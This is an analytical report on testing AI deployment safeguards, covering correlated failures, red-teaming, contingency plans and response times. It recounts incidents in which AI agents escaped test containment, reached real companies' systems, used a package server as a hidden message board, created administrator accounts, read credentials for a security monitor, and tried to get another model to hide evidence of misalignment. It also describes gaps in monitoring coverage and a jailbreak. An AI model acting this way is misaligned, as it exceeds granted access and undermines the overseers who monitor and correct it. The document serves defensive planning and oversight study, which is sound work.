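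Suppose that on the second Saturday night the engineer opens a flag after ten minutes, but needs another 105 to find out whether pausing the session would interrupt a customer's payroll. The decision takes 115 minutes, so the release has to wait. The second model worked, and the engineer was awake and careful. The company had assumed, without writing it down, that the engineer would know what each customer was using the agent for. It could ask customers which work it may safely interrupt, or tell engineers to pause first and investigate afterwards, and then repeat the exercise. A tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through a scenario, might have raised the same question but couldn't have measured how long the engineer took to answer it.

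If the engineers had instead decided on each of 30 planted flags within an hour, the true rate of late decisions could still be as high as about one in ten, by the rule of three. At 40 flags a day, that would be about four late decisions a day.

### Safeguards that fail together

A plan with several safeguards usually assumes that they fail independently. Suppose that three safeguards check the coding agent's commands. The customer's engineer reads the agent's description of each command, the second model reads the agent's logs, and a filter compares each command with the agent's summary of its task. Each misses 10% of harmful commands. If the misses are unrelated, the share that gets past all three is:

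0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

But all three safeguards rely on what the agent writes about its own work. Suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's misses happen because the agent left out something that all three needed to know. That shared cause defeats all three safeguards for 1% of harmful commands. Each safeguard also misses another 9% for reasons of its own, and if those misses are unrelated, the total is about:

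0.01 + (0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09) = 0.0107, or 1.1%

So nearly 11 times as many harmful commands get through as the company expected, although each safeguard is as good as its own test showed. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind would only reduce the share that gets through from 1.07% to 1.01%, because the shared cause would defeat the new one as well. Making the shared cause half as common would reduce it to about 0.6%. The company would therefore gain much more by giving one safeguard its own source of information, such as a record of commands that the customer's system keeps and the agent can't edit.

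A red team can test for this by giving each safeguard the same 1,000 harmful commands, with the other safeguards switched off, and listing the ones it misses. If each safeguard misses 10% of the commands, about one command should appear on all three lists if the safeguards are independent, and about 11 if a tenth of the misses share a cause. The team needs the lists because the miss rates alone would be the same in both cases. With only 200 commands, the team would have about a 12% chance of finding none on all three lists even if the shared cause existed. The team also has to vary the commands, since 1,000 versions of one idea test only that idea.

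The blowout preventer in the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed 11 people, had redundant units that shared a way of failing. A blowout preventer is a stack of valves on top of an oil well that should seal the well if oil or gas surges up. Leveson lists Deepwater Horizon among the accidents in systems where earlier calculations had put the chance of an accident at one in a billion or less. Multiplication easily produces numbers that small. If three units each fail once in 1,000 demands, the calculated chance that all three fail together is one in a billion, but that is correct only if nothing can disable all three, such as a shared power supply that fails or a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake on each.

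Developers can design systems to avoid some shared causes of failure. IT之家 reports that OpenAI built its control for stopping research workloads into the infrastructure that runs its models, so the control doesn't depend on each research project having its own way to shut down. A red team could then look for anything the control and the workloads still share, such as the staff who maintain both.

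### Tests that reached real companies

Red-teaming relies on assumptions too. In 2026 several developers learned that the environments where they tested their models' hacking skills were connected to the internet, contrary to what they had believed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three of its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests involving Irregular, a company that builds and helps to run cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, some machines did have access, and neither company knew. The models' task was to break into a fictional target, and most of the time they thought the real systems were part of the exercise.

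Other developers had similar trouble with Irregular's tests:

- Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).
- Meta disclosed in August that a model had got into an outside company's system after an error in the test environment, according to The Insider's *Gemini во время тестов взломал три компании*.
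- OpenAI reported that a model had reached a real website through a misconfigured test, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, yapay zeka modellerinin sınırların dışına çıktığını açıkladı*. This was separate from the Hugging Face incident.

Four leading developers used the same testing partner, Irregular, and all of them depended on it having set up its environments correctly. Before any trouble was reported, a reviewer might have mistaken this for four independent pieces of evidence that the tests were safe. Irregular says it has fixed the known faults and added safeguards.

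The developers' test scores would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, but it began its review only on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. Of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, six had reached real organisations. Someone who read 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one of the six. When Anthropic published its account, it had been able to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

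Public reports are also a poor guide to how often this happens. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Irregular told Google about the incidents in late July, and that Google confirmed them only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September. Google had at first decided not to make them public because they had caused no damage.

Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and Google doesn't consider its own a case of misalignment. The models' behaviour still mattered, since Anthropic's newest model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, while the oldest carried on. But the operational failure reveals more about the plan. Anthropic had left off the safeguards that its customers get because it wanted to measure what the models could do, so the tests were safe only if the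 isolation held. The company now says that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand, and monitoring the tests as they ran, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. A red team asked to prove that the test machines were online could have tried to load an ordinary web page, without using an AI model.

### OpenAI's attacks on its own containment

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI removed many of the connections that a model in training might use to reach the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. On 20 September, a configuration error still gave a research model limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company paused training of its most capable models, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found,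 and resumed training on 1 October.

Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents discovered vulnerabilities in "almost every one" of the services it had kept, which gave them limited forms of internet access. Such services can be a shared cause of failure. A developer needs logs to see what a model is doing, so a fault in a logging service could weaken monitoring and containment at once.

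OpenAI's overall conclusion was favourable but narrow. According to its statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding what they were doing from the company's monitors. There could still be routes that are hard to exploit, or that the monitors would notice. The conclusion depends on the monitors working and on someone acting on their alerts, so it doesn't show that containment would hold if monitoring failed.

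In November 2026, OpenAI described this red-teaming as continuous. Teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries, or communicate with agents they should be isolated from. Repeating the attacks makes sense because both the models and the barriers keep changing. OpenAI has also made red-teaming with large amounts of computing power part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training and evaluation can proceed securely. The results could therefore change a decision, especially if the company decides in advance which findings would stop a training run.

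Using the strongest models as attackers tests the barriers against the abilities that the barriers have to contain. The results are reliable only if the attackers try their hardest and report everything they find. METR (2026) noted in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that the incidents OpenAI had shared with it included attempts to get another instance of a model to conceal evidence of misalignment. A red-team agent with the same tendency might leave weaknesses out of its report. OpenAI could check for this by planting known weaknesses in a copy of the environment and counting how many the agents report.

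OpenAI also acknowledges that more powerful models may discover weaknesses nobody knows about yet, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. A red-team attack on containment could also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes training guidelines, published by OpenAI in September, that recommend repeated red-teaming with partly trained models, subject to a safety analysis. Those guidelines don't cover deployment, so however well the barriers around a training run hold, the coding agent's company would learn nothing from them about whether its customers will keep human approval on.

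### When a red team finds nothing

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a plan has a serious weakness, and that a red team would have a 40% chance of finding it if it exists. If the team finds nothing, the probability of a weakness falls only to 37.5%. How far it should fall in a real case depends on what the team looked for, how long it had, and how free it was to look and report.

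Developers often decide much of the scope of red-teaming. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explains that the company's internal teams set the first priorities for outside red-teamers, based on their knowledge of the model. This saves the outsiders time, but it can pass the company's blind spots on to them. The coding agent's company could let outsiders choose their own targets for part of the exercise.

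Giving a red team more time can change its findings as well as add to them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The team first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to attackers because of OpenAI's other protections. After more analysis, it combined them with another kind of weakness and got past those protections about half the time. If the exercise had been shorter, the team might have reported both flaws as harmless. Leveson warns that people often stop searching once they have found one possible cause of an event, and a deadline gives a red team another reason to stop.

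Outsiders with enough access can check things that the developer's own tests leave out. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities. They also estimated that the system could monitor only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If a monitor caught 99% of the harmful actions it checked, but checked only 75% to 94% of them, it would catch about 74% to 93% overall. A test of the monitor's accuracy on the actions it checked would give the 99% figure but miss the gap in coverage. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review, so the estimate describes an earlier version.

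Access like this may become more important if models appear to improve. METR says it could become more worried if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models may have learned to evade detection. It believes ordinary tests before release can't settle whether they have, since an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

The METR and Redwood researchers had that access at OpenAI but gave up some independence to get it. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed, though they expect more transparency in future. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production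 safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The coding agent's company could write a second visit into the red team's contract, so that the people who found each weakness can check whether it has been fixed.

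## How can scenario exercises expose a contingency phase that nobody has defined?

A red team can try to make an engineer miss a deadline only if the plan sets one. The coding agent's plan ends with "If there is a serious problem, the team will respond as appropriate," which doesn't set a deadline. Someone could later describe any emergency response as appropriate.

### A test with seven parts

A plan has a defined contingency phase if it settles seven things:

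| Part | What the plan has to settle | What "respond as appropriate" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that starts the response | Whether one lost file is a serious problem |
| Decision-maker | One role, with a deputy | Which member of the team decides |
| Authority | What that person may do without asking | Whether an engineer may cut off a paying customer |
| Action | What happens to the system | Anything from an email to a shutdown |
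| Resources | The staff and tools that the action needs | Whether anyone has built a restricted mode |
| Time limit | The latest moment for the action | Whether Monday morning is soon enough |
| Exit condition | What must be true before normal service resumes | Whether it resumes when customers stop complaining |

A reviewer can describe an emergency to two staff members separately and ask each to write down who will do what, and by when. If their answers differ, the plan hasn't settled those questions, even if its wording seemed clear.

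The old line fails on every part. A version that passes might read:

> If the second model flags a command that would destroy a customer's data, or a customer reports missing data, the engineer on duty will put that customer's agent into restricted mode within 30 minutes, without asking anyone. If she doesn't answer within 10 minutes, the engineer on call will do it with the same powers. If three customers lose data within 24 hours, the engineer will restrict all 200 customers' agents. Two support staff will phone the customers, working from a list of what each one uses the agent for. Normal service will resume once another engineer has found the cause and the repaired agent has passed the planted-session test.

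In restricted mode the agent can't change live systems. The condition for leaving this mode is easy to forget, but it affects what people do at the start. An engineer who doesn't know how a restriction will end may hesitate to impose it, and once she has, she will face growing pressure to lift it.

The new line is also easier to criticise, because a reviewer can ask why the limit is 30 minutes or whether the restricted mode exists yet. But nobody can tell from reading it whether the staff could carry it out.

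### The planning for post-war Iraq

Military plans can have the same gap. In 2002, US Central Command prepared slides to brief President Bush and his advisers on a possible invasion of Iraq. Battle and Blanton (2007) published the declassified slides in *TOP SECRET POLO STEP*. The slides list the length of Phase IV, the period after the main fighting, as "unknown" and "months". One of the phase's tasks was to "establish a secure environment". Taken alone, that phrase specifies a result but not who would achieve it or what they would do if they couldn't.

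The troop numbers were much more exact. Gulf News' *US planned 2006 Iraq exit* describes a slide showing US ground forces falling from 270,000 to 5,000 within 45 months, by December 2006, as Iraq moved from "stabilisation" to "recovery" and beyond. So the planners had a precise figure for the end of a phase whose length they called unknown. The figure made sense only if events went well. The planners' key assumptions were similarly optimistic, and included that a credible provisional government would be in place by the day of the invasion and that Iraqi troops would stay in their garrisons.

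The US had about 140,000 troops in Iraq in December 2006 (Salon, 2007), 28 times the number on the slide. The next month, the president said he needed to send 21,500 more.

The plan that the commanders eventually used was closer to an earlier version with a larger invasion force than to the slides, so the slides are better evidence of what the country's leaders heard that summer than of what the Army was later told to do. But RAND's *After Saddam* found the same optimism among senior policymakers throughout the government, who expected a stable security situation and working Iraqi ministries. Bensahel (2006), in *Mission Not Accomplished*, lists a lack of contingency planning for other outcomes among the main faults of the pre-war process. According to *ON POINT II*, a US Army history, Central Command's staff spent more of its planning time on assembling forces in Kuwait and on the first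 attacks than on what might follow the fall of the regime.

A 1999 war game called Desert Crossing had already exposed the problem. General Anthony Zinni, who then led Central Command, held it to examine Iraq after Saddam Hussein. According to the Hoover Institution, more than 70 people took part, from the military, the State Department, the CIA and other agencies. Their report, described in *Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006), warned of rival forces competing for power, division along religious and ethnic lines, and possibly widespread bloodshed. Zinni says he then asked other departments to take on parts of a reconstruction plan, and they weren't interested. When an invasion looked likely, he phoned his old command to recommend Desert Crossing, and the staff told him they had never heard of it.

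Zinni told this story after the war, when it reflected well on him, but the 1999 documents support his account of what the game found. They also suggest that more troops would not have been enough, as resources are only one of the seven parts. Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive, which published the documents, told the Associated Press that the game pointed to a failed state even with 400,000 troops (CBS News, *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems*).

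### Building scenarios from broken assumptions

The planners of 2002 varied how the war would begin but kept the same assumptions about its aftermath. Battle and Blanton describe versions of the plan for "robust", "reduced" and "unilateral" allied support, and for different amounts of warning before the attack.

Planners who start from likely futures can easily do the same. Suppose a plan has ten load-bearing assumptions, each with an independent 10% chance of failing during the year. The most likely single future is that none fails, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that one particular assumption fails and the others hold is only about 4%, so a planner who wants likely scenarios will leave out every such scenario. Yet the chance that at least one assumption fails is about 65%.

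A better scenario begins with an assumption that has already failed, chosen because the plan depends on it and it could plausibly prove false. For the coding agent, the designer might suppose that an update has shortened the agent's logs and the second model has stopped flagging suspicious sessions.

The designer then works out what the staff would notice first. In this case no flag arrives, so the first sign is a phone call from a customer whose records have vanished. The scenario should open with that call and keep the cause hidden, because in a real emergency nobody would announce it.

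Finally, the designer looks for parts of the response that depend on the same assumption. The shortened logs that kept the second model from detecting the problem will also make it hard to find out what went wrong, and the company has promised to keep the agent restricted until someone does. One small fault therefore tests both the trigger and the exit condition. If flags had been the only trigger, the response would never have started.

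### Running the exercise

RAND's exercises on AI emergencies show that a tabletop exercise needs few people and little time. In the format that *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes, 10 to 16 people discuss a crisis for two hours without preparing. An expert briefs them, a facilitator leads the discussion, and a notetaker records it. Halfway through, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and at the end the participants judge their earlier decisions.

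The coding agent's company could use this format with more frequent changes. Its scenario might start at three o'clock on a Sunday morning:

| Time | New information | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | A clinic has lost Monday's appointments | No flag has arrived, only a phone call |
| 03:20 | A warehouse has lost its stock records | The engineer on duty drops out, and her replacement started last week |
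| 03:40 | The clinic asks the company to leave the agent running, because it is restoring the appointments | The engineer has to protect the clinic's data and keep its service going |
| 04:10 | A third customer reports missing data | The plan now calls for restricting all 200, including one whose agent is halfway through moving a database |
| 05:00 | The security team wants the affected machines left untouched as evidence, and the customers want them repaired | The same two people would have to do both |
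| 09:00 | The sales director asks when service will return | The logs don't show the cause |

The facilitator reveals each item at its scheduled time, even if the group hasn't finished with the previous one. Participants can ask for facts, but the facilitator tells them only what they could really find out at that hour.

To test for missing staff, the facilitator can ask whoever has answered the most questions to leave the room. If the others can't continue, the company has been relying on someone who isn't in the plan. To test for conflicting duties, the facilitator can give each participant a private card with a responsibility, such as preserving evidence or meeting the service times in a contract. At 03:40 the plan requires the engineer to restrict the clinic's agent within 30 minutes of the clinic's call, but the clinic wants the agent to continue. If she agrees, the company should decide,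 in writing, whether a customer may refuse a restriction.

RAND's notetakers looked for the judgments that decisions depended on, and for the capabilities and plans that participants wanted, including those they only implied. In the company's exercise, the notetaker should write down each decision, who made it, and why that person believed they had the authority. The most useful entries are the questions that nobody could answer and the steps that people improvised, because they show which parts of the contingency phase nobody has defined. The company has to measure response times separately.

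Desert Crossing is a reason to assign each finding to a named person with a deadline. That person has to change the plan, and someone else has to check before release that the change was made.

### What exercises and plans for AI have found

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a developer could restrict or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. The options range from blocking particular users to shutting the model down, and include limiting how often people can use it and removing features or uses.

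Their process has four stages. During preparation, the developer studies possible threats, sets triggers, gives people the authority to act, and agrees with customers on a fallback in case the model becomes unavailable. During monitoring and analysis, it watches for the triggers and separates real incidents from false alarms. During execution, it alerts the authorities, applies the restriction and switches customers to their fallback. Recovery and follow-up covers the repair, the return of service and a review of what went wrong. Most of the seven parts belong to preparation, so a developer that waits for an incident will have to settle them while responding to it.

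In one example from O'Brien and colleagues, a user designs a dangerous new pathogen with the model's help. The developer calls an emergency meeting and decides to let only safety-critical customers keep the model, while everyone else goes back to its predecessor until the problem is solved. This example has a trigger, an action and an exit condition, but no decision-maker or time limit. O'Brien and colleagues let each developer decide how to divide authority, but they want the plan to state the division and include a chain of command in case senior people can't be reached. They mention Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. They also suggest automatic restrictions where a person would be too slow, and manual ones for cases that no threshold covers.

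In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should start an emergency response. Companies' published safety frameworks also lacked a consistent approach to escalation. The report recommends that developers define how they will escalate an incident and practise doing so regularly. Gruetzemacher (2026) likewise found very little work on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control.

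Some of this work has begun. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities classify AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that a national standards committee has issued an emergency guide for generative AI services. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs by level. Level 3, for example, means that several incidents in real use show the same pattern across different deployments. A developer could use such a level as a trigger, but would still have to decide what to do when that level is reached.

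Smith and colleagues describe exercises held over two months from spring 2025 with 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former US government officials and 33 were analysts. Participants played the president's senior security advisers. They first faced a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out.

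The participants wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down the affected systems, and thought the US had not done the work to produce one. They were unsure whether a coordinated shutdown was even possible. Their preferred responses depended heavily on who was behind the attack. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help to contain it. Some therefore looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. The coding agent's restricted mode has the same advantage, because the engineer can use it before she knows whether the cause is an attacker, a software fault or the agent itself.

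*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and the government had funded its developer. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risk, and acting against the company meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project.

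Officials and analysts in four countries noticed similar gaps, but this is weaker evidence than four independent findings because RAND helped design all the exercises and used the same basic method. The scenarios were also severe enough to make almost any government feel unprepared. The exercises show what participants found missing, but without comparison groups they can't show that a plan with agreed thresholds would have led to better decisions.

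### Withdrawing a system

Ending access may be the simplest part of withdrawing a system. O'Brien and colleagues cite two models that companies withdrew soon after release, Microsoft's Tay within 16 hours and Meta's Galactica within three days. Few customers could have come to depend on either in that time. Suddenly shutting down a model after a year of use could break other companies' products and, in some industries, lead to deaths. A developer may therefore keep a dangerous model running to avoid the harm from shutting it down.

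To avoid this, the developer and its customers can agree on fallbacks before release. A customer might return to an older model, ordinary software, or human operators. The coding agent's company could write these fallbacks into its contracts and ask each customer to work for one day without the agent, because it is also optimistic to assume that an untested fallback will work. O'Brien and colleagues add that for some uses, relying on a fallback may be riskier than limiting the role of AI from the start.

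Letting important customers keep access while shutting everyone else out can also fail. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company considers this but decides against it because attackers could break into the approved customers' accounts and continue from there.

The developer may not control every copy of the model, because partners can hold its weights on their own servers. The plan therefore has to specify who will switch those copies off and how quickly. It also has to cover effects that continue after a complete shutdown, such as deletions that the coding agent has already scheduled on customers' machines.

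O'Brien and colleagues leave downloadable weights out of their framework because developers largely can't enforce its restrictions on them. The European exercises included this problem in their second half, when a competitor released an open-weight model with equivalent abilities and few safety constraints, and the officials lost the influence they'd had over FlowGPT's developer. Among other things, they discussed protecting vulnerable infrastructure.

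A contingency phase for downloadable weights can still have all seven parts, but its action has to be something other than withdrawal, such as warning likely targets or helping them repair their systems. These actions take time and depend on people the developer doesn't employ. If an exercise before release shows that no such action would prevent serious harm, the developer can still choose a different form of release.

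### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5, a model it wanted to keep in service. It had released the model on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models.

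An export-control order therefore caused the suspension, and the models had not escaped anyone's control. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The technique got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic says that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The company has an interest in making the problem look small, but the problem's size hardly matters for its contingency planning, because it had to withdraw the models either way.

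The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. A plan to restrict a model "by account" works only if the developer knows the relevant fact about each account. The order may also have prevented some of the company's own staff from accessing the models they needed to repair.

The effect on customers depended on how they used Fable 5. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that new sessions in Anthropic's products went to the user's default model or to an older one, Opus 4.8. Sessions already running on Fable 5 ended in errors, and requests from other companies' software failed until those companies changed models. *Grounded*, from the newsletter aicentral, puts the cut-off at 9:59 p.m. or earlier, less than five hours after the order,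 but it gets the weekdays of the release and the order wrong, so the time may be unreliable. Fable 5 was only three days old, and customers who had built on it for a year would have had much more to repair.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone had set an exit condition when the suspension began. The company observes that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards.

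Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much new capability they give an attacker, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could use them in an attack, and how easy they are to find. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start "preliminary mitigations" immediately after confirming the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. This plan has a trigger, some staff and a rough time limit, but the action it describes is still not much more specific than "respond as appropriate".

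### When nobody imagined the problem

Teams can rehearse only the scenarios that an exercise's designers thought of, and few designers would have written one in which the government bans foreign users three days after a release. Practising several emergencies may also make a team feel ready for one that has nothing in common with them.

Exercise designers don't need to predict the exact event. Any scenario that required Anthropic to cut off one group of users by the evening could have revealed that it couldn't tell who belonged to the group. A missing deputy or exit condition will also cause trouble in many emergencies. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training staff for risks that nobody has identified yet, using general severity levels, temporary restrictions for use during an investigation, and people to call.

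Designers can also give up some control over the scenario. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million US war game, the opposing side attacked from commercial ships and by other unconventional means. It defeated a simulated Navy battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2024). The coding agent's company could have one person play the failing agent, with its real permissions, and choose what goes wrong next. Someone who knows the customers' systems but did not help write the plan would be a good choice.

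This still leaves out harms that none of the participants would recognise, a gap that is most serious for models with downloadable weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it while investigating a problem nobody foresaw, but it can't restrict copies that people have already downloaded.

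## Would the developer notice a failure and stop it in time?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it, but this prevents harm only if the company acts soon enough. Its release plan therefore has to meet a condition about time:

detection time + decision time + action time < response window

Detection time runs from the start of the failure until someone with the power to stop the system knows about it. Decision time runs from then until that person gives the order, and action time runs from the order until the system can do no more damage. The coding agent's company allowed 5 minutes for detection, 60 for the decision and 5 for action, within a response window of 120 minutes.

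### How to estimate the times

The response window depends on the harm, not on the company's staff, so the company can measure it without involving them. It can run a harmful session on a copy of a customer's system and record how long the session takes to destroy data beyond recovery. The test should include the customers with the least protection, such as any who let the agent manage their backups.

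To measure how long detection takes, the company can plant harmful sessions and record when the engineer on duty sees each alert. Using the time when the second model writes the alert would understate the delay, because no one can act on an alert before seeing it. If the engineer can't suspend a customer, the measurement should continue until the alert reaches a manager who can.

The developer can measure decision times in unannounced drills like the red team's, counting every phone call and every search for information about the customer. Action time doesn't end until the commands the agent has already scheduled have stopped too.

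The company should also time some drills from start to finish, because separate tests miss the delays between steps. If an alert waits 20 minutes in a shared inbox, that delay wouldn't show up in a test of the second model, or in a test of the engineer that starts when she opens the alert.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose the company runs 20 drills. In 18 of them the engineer takes 20 minutes to decide, and in the other two she takes 120 because she can't reach her manager. Her average is 30 minutes. With 5 minutes for detection and 5 for action, the average response takes 40 minutes, which is a third of the window. But in two drills the response takes 130 minutes and comes too late.

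An average detection time also leaves out the failures that nobody detects. If the second model flags 45 of 50 planted sessions after five minutes each and misses the other five, its average detection time is still five minutes. If missed sessions and slow decisions are unrelated, the company will stop 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of harmful sessions in time. With six harmful sessions in a year, the chance that at least one isn't stopped in time is 1 − 0.81⁶, or about 72%.

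The window varies as well. If a quarter of customers have a window of 30 minutes and the rest have 150, the average is 120. A response that always takes 40 minutes will be too late for every customer with the shorter window, even though it is well under the average.

Delays also tend to occur together. A faulty update could make the agent fail for 30 customers at once, and if each flag takes 20 minutes to handle, the last customer would wait ten hours. The most useful figure is therefore the share of planted failures that the company stops before they do harm, reported separately for nights, busy periods and customers with short windows.

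### The Hugging Face incident as a series of decisions

OpenAI has published enough about the Hugging Face incident to apply the condition using real numbers. The agents involved were either being trained or taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI meant many of them to work alone and offline, but they could reach a shared server that supplied software packages. They used it to leave one another messages and later to access the internet.

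The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's technical report, with times in UTC. In the table, the breach starts at 04:38 on 11 July, when an agent first got confidential information from one of Hugging Face's servers.

| Date | What there was to notice | What people did | Distance from the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders of incident response remain unaware of the message board | 45 days before |
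| 27 June | A security tool detects scanning of the internal network, and responders trace it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 2 weeks before |
| 5 July | The package server has crashed, and responders find that an intruder has administrator access | They take the server offline, cancel the agents' credentials and start a rebuild | 5 days before |
| 7 July | The repairs are in place | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations | 4 days before |
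| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | Nobody responds | 76.5 hours before |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident | The next day, OpenAI asks as a customer whether its own data is affected | 5 days after |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool flags unusual account activity connected with the package server | Responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37 | 8 days after |

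Counting from 8 July, OpenAI had about 76.5 hours to respond. Detection took 276 hours and responders needed another 5.5 to begin stopping the runs, about 3.7 times as long as the time available. Counting from 26 May, the response was still too late, because OpenAI had 45 days and took 54.

The agents first reached the internet through the package server on 26 May, and an internal team noticed at around the same time. But the people who led the response on 5 July still didn't know that agents had been communicating. News of a failure therefore has to reach someone who can stop the system, because people in a company can know about a problem for weeks without being able to act on it.

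OpenAI found no evidence that the agents' activity on Hugging Face in May was part of the later breach. But the model mainly responsible for the breach trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open, and OpenAI found that the model's training had rewarded some attempts to probe the surrounding systems. An earlier halt might have closed the route and also kept the model from learning some of this behaviour.

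The decision on 27 June is harder to explain. Staff advised that the run could continue even though responders had worked out that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to get into the rest of the network. Perhaps signs of an attack seemed normal during a test of hacking. The coding agent's company could make a similar mistake, because deleting thousands of records is usually alarming but is routine when a customer is moving a database. An alert would be easier to judge if it showed whether the records were part of the agent's task.

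OpenAI was partly lucky to discover the problem on 5 July. Responders investigated because heavy traffic from the agents had crashed the server, and agents that sent less traffic might not have crashed it. The repair was quick, and a rebuilt server was online less than five and a half hours after responders opened the incident. The agents' first three recorded attempts to get out through the rebuilt server failed, but less than 47 hours after the rebuild they had found another way out.

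Responders had closed the weaknesses they knew about, but the agents still had the same tasks and tendency to look for a way out. OpenAI could have restarted a few runs first and watched their outgoing traffic for several days before restarting the rest. That would have tested whether the agents had stopped getting out, not only whether one route was closed.

OpenAI already had a monitoring tool that could have helped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was monitoring models' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. Reuters' sources had described a similar gap in July, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. The Decoder's article adds that the models ran without their usual safeguards because OpenAI assumed they would stay inside their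 test environment. If that assumption failed, both the safeguards and the monitoring would be missing when they were needed.

### What happened after the alert

The 19 July alert reached people who could stop the runs, but the agents kept working while responders investigated. Within 2 hours and 40 minutes of the alert, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so a slow decision can make the next failure harder to detect. One agent solved its assigned ExploitGym challenge three minutes before responders began to stop the runs.

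Responders also had to do more than stop the runs. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 parts of the package server that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped. They then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. A plan that counts action time only until the first successful shutdown will leave out most of this work.

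Hugging Face knew that it had been attacked before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after finding that agents had collected credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced in response to the attack. If a developer relies on victims to report trouble, its detection time has to include both the victim's investigation and the time it takes to trace the attack to the developer's system.

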